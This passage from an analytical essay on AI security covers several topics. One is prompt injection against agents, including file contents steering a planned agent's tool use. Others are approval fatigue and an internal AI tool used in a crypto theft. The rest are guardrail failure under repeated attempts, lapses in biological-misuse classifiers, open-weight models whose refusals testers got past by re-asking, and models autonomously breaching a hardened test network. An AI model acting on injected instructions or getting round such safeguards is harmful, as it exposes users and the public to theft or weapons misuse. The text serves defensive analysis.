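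A similar task defeated CaMeL's fixed plans when its policies were off. The user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. An attacker who controlled the file could therefore make the agent use any tool without changing the plan.

How much users leave to the agent therefore affects their security. *AutoDojo* sorted tasks by how precisely the user had specified them. In banking tasks with an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of actions to the agent. The rate fell to 23.2% for partly specified tasks and 13.9% for fully specified ones. Anna would be safer telling her assistant to send the price list to the person who wrote the email than telling it to deal with the email. But she would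 have to read the email first, which is part of the work she wanted to avoid.

### When people approve everything

Human approval only partly solves this problem. Anna can check the reply and its attachment before they go out, and if she is attentive, she will notice a contract where the price list should be. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user can miss data hidden in characters that don't appear on the screen, and that checking is much harder through a voice assistant. For an agent that writes software, they found approval both burdensome and unreliable, because there are many ways to hide something harmful in code.

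Fatigue is the more ordinary danger. In an invented example, the assistant asks Anna for approval 40 times a day, and one request in 10,000 is malicious. She will see a malicious request about once every 250 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. If by then she reads only one request in five carefully, and recognises 90% of the attacks she reads carefully, she will stop only 18% of attacks. Fatigue affects experts too. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

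It makes sense to ask for approval only in the few cases that need it, because Anna might read every request if she got two a day instead of 40. CaMeL can send mail to known addresses without asking and check with the user only about unknown ones. *PACE* (2026) describes another system, RTBAS, that asks for confirmation only when its automatic checks can't establish that an action is safe.

Meta expects some useful agents to run in the background, where interruptions are impractical, and is studying whether other AI agents could supervise them. A supervising agent doesn't get tired as a human would, but an attacker can try to deceive it too if it reads the same untrusted text.

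### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its internal AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, which North Korea denied. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's initial report. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's digital wallets downloaded a tampered installer while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords and keys involved, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they lured another employee into a fake job interview and got him to download a coding assignment that infected his work computer.

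On 20 October, the attackers used this computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' devices. One of the engineers had permission to install software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers used that permission and stolen credentials to run a program that reached the service that authorises transactions.

Binance's AI tool helped the attackers get from one employee's computer to two others, but none of the published accounts explains how they used it or mentions prompt injection. The attackers may simply have given it orders from the infected computer. The theft shows the danger of giving an internal tool too much access, but it is not evidence of how well the defences against prompt injection work. Meta's rule, for example, would let an internal coding agent reach sensitive systems and change them if it reads only material from trusted authors, and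 an attacker who controls an employee's computer can pass for one.

Binance's response in June dealt with the infected computer, but the attackers kept the information they had gathered. In October, Binance had nine days to notice that they controlled the engineers' devices, but very little time to respond once the theft began. According to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*, the thieves moved 233 million units of one currency, XRP, in four minutes and could still transfer some funds after Binance had halted withdrawals. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that the company has since rebuilt the wallet system, its internal AI tools and their access controls. By early November, it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, less than half of what the thieves had taken.

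## Harms that cannot be undone or contained in time, 2023–2026

Spam filter operators rarely face anything like the Binance theft, because ordinary spam meets four conditions that make limiting damage a sensible strategy. The attacks are visible because recipients report them. Each successful attack does little harm, since an unwanted advertisement wastes only a few seconds. Recipients can undo the harm by deleting the message. Defenders can also act faster than attackers, as Proofpoint did by changing its spam rules every five minutes.

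Other attacks fail at least one of these conditions.

| Attack | Visible? | Little harm per success? | Reversible? | Defenders faster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Getting help with a biological weapon | Often, on the developer's own service | No | No | Only if they act before the attacker uses the weapon |
| Misusing a downloaded model | Not to its developer | Depends on the use | The release is not | No, the developer can't repair the copy |
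| Automated break-in | If somebody is watching | Depends on the network | Partly | Not if staff work only office hours |

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.**

If a guardrail stops 99.9% of attempts, the chance that it stops 1,000 in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

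| Attempts | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

A spam filter works well if it lets through one spam message in 1,000. If a single success could kill many people, even a success rate of one in 10,000 is far too high, because it gives attackers about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The danger is the same whether one person makes all 1,000 attempts or 1,000 people make one each. Keeping the chance below 1% requires a success rate of about one in 100,000. To confirm that rate by trial, a tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a success, and would learn only about the kinds of attack tried.

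Blocking accounts reduces n, the number of attempts an attacker gets. When the overall chance of success is small, it is roughly n × p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so cutting n tenfold helps about as much as cutting p tenfold. Suppose an operator closes each account after five failed attempts, and an attacker can obtain 20 accounts. The attacker then gets 100 attempts instead of 1,000, and at p = 0.001 the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 9.5%. If the operator notices only half of the failures, the attacker gets about 200 attempts, and the chance rises to 18%.

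An operator can also leave a suspicious account open and make its attempts less likely to succeed. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust for users flagged as potentially high risk. As a hypothetical example, if the success rate drops from 0.001 to 0.0001 after an account's first five attempts, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is only about 10%. Attackers who are banned know they need a new account, while those who are treated more strictly may not realize it.

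Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a prompt that the guardrail always catches, so 1,000 attempts may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. But once somebody finds a prompt that works, they can reuse or publish it.

### Safeguards against biological misuse

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed only the first. It had found this judgment much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

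The second threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" such attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but now covers only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR have urged Anthropic to commission independent risk assessments and work with third parties on new tests.

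Anthropic's protections combine several methods that earlier defenders used. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated in October 2026, lists classifiers that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, bounties, intelligence about attackers, and security measures against theft of the model. More powerful classifiers, which Anthropic described in an earlier plan, look for jailbreaks after a conversation ends.

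Checking afterwards can't take back an answer, but it may still help, because turning instructions into a weapon takes a great deal of work. A developer who discovers the jailbreak during that time can close the account and alert the authorities. Anthropic (2026) reported disrupting biological misuse, among other abuses, between December 2025 and August 2026, and sharing information with authorities where appropriate. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company banned accounts and described five cases of research with both peaceful and harmful uses. Monitoring therefore catches some suspicious work, but we can't tell from these cases how much it misses.

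The argument for layers is that an attacker has to get past all of them. If the blocking classifier misses one dangerous request in 1,000 and later checks miss one in ten, only one in 10,000 goes unnoticed, assuming the layers fail independently.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the classifiers gave no protection there, however robust they were. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors' screening was too weak to stop even an attacker with basic skills.

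Anthropic later had a model search all the contractors' messages, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and deliberate safety tests accounted for 378 more. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the 378 chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. With a sample that small, about a tenth of the 378 could have been concerning without any appearing in it. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most conversations were short. But it also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar gaps it didn't know about.

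In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. By then, The Next Web reports, the route had been open for several weeks, with Mythos Preview available for about two of them. Measured from when the route opened, containment took weeks.

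Automation is also weakening the evidence from bounties. Anthropic built a system that attacks its biological classifiers and compared it with the best human entries from bounties held between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the human entries in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. Anthropic can use the system to find weaknesses before criminals do, but a criminal with a similar tool would no longer need weeks of expert work. Anthropic hasn't yet published the details, so outsiders can't judge how easily somebody could build a similar system.

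Anthropic expects its protections to remain sufficient but says that it cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

All of these protections require the developer to control access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone can download and run it. Users can then keep their data private, adapt the model to their needs, and rely on it not to change. Researchers can study it in ways a closed service doesn't allow.

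*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor users, ban them, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. An attacker can practise in private, with no limit on attempts except the cost of computing. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. If somebody finds a dangerous use after release, there is no upper limit on how long it could take to contain.

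Attempts can also be cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.6. The extra attempts help only if each has some chance of success, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the network than the leading closed models.

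Some researchers try to build protection into a model's parameters, either by removing dangerous knowledge or by making the model resist retraining. Rando and colleagues consider this harder than defending an image classifier, because the attacker can change the model as well as its input. Other researchers have already broken many of the proposed defences. Removal is also hard to verify, since a model that no longer outputs a fact may still hold it in its parameters. And developers who want to remove knowledge of biological weapons usually still want the model to be good at biology.

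In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap also applies to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, open models could match it between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the largest recent jumps in ability.

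### Attackers that work through the night

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor on a simulated company network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research section in all 12 runs. That result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence.

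The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

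At the median speed, an attack that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish at about 9:25 on Saturday morning. A security team that worked only on weekdays would return almost two days later. Updating a guardrail model in "several days to weeks", as Cisco does, would also be too slow to stop such an attack in progress.

Automated protection ran on the network's computers, but no person or AI system responded to alerts, so the 15.4 hours is how long the attack took with no one responding. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. An attacker who had to avoid notice might need longer, and a real one would also have to get into the network first. However, AISI noted that better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

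When a team is monitoring for attacks, the formula for repeated attempts favours the defender, because each hour is another chance to notice the attack. Suppose the team has a 10% chance of noticing it in each hour, independently of the other hours. If the attack takes 15 hours, the team has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of noticing it before it ends. That falls to 41% if the attack takes five hours. The team would need an hourly chance of about 27% to get back to 79%, and it would still need time to respond.

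According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, monitor their systems continuously, and prepare to isolate and restore them.

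Attacks outside the laboratory offer similar but less clear evidence. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may reflect greater awareness. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, but that the NCSC found them faster, more persistent and cheaper. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools also appeared to have enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November. Some of the department's services were still offline a week later, but benefit payments continued, so it could limit the harm even though it could not repair everything quickly.

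Defenders can automate their work too. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, beginning with cyberattacks on some of its products.

### Stronger models or fewer users

Rando and colleagues argue that rare successful attacks matter more as models become more capable. When one successful attack is enough to cause serious harm, an average success rate is a poor measure of safety. Raff and colleagues' cost formula also favours giving up a great deal of accuracy for robustness when an attack is extremely harmful. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gives another reason to care about the worst case, arguing that if a determined attacker can't make a model do something, the model is also very unlikely to do it by accident.

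Nobody knows how to build a language model that is robust in the worst case, so a rule requiring worst-case robustness before release would currently keep every model with dangerous abilities off the market. Carlini advises researchers to choose problems they can solve without first solving adversarial examples.

Withholding a dangerous ability is one way to do that, and it follows the NCSC's advice not to use a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. Anthropic does this in part. It offers Mythos 5.1 directly only to vetted people and organisations. Claude Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 on general sale. Anthropic reports that its performance falls to about the level of the older Opus 4.8 wherever the safety classifiers are triggered, so someone whose request triggers them gains little from the newer model.

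Restricting access reduces the number of attempts as well as the harm, but it depends on good vetting and secure systems. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview got past both. Restricting access also keeps useful abilities from honest researchers who don't qualify, and one company can't prevent others from releasing similar models. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned on 5 December 2026 that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

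If open models keep trailing the strongest closed models by four to seven months, withholding an ability mainly delays its spread. Defenders against cyberattacks can use those months to repair their software with the help of the closed models. Defending against biological weapons requires preparations outside the computer industry. If its models cross the second threshold, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to them early.
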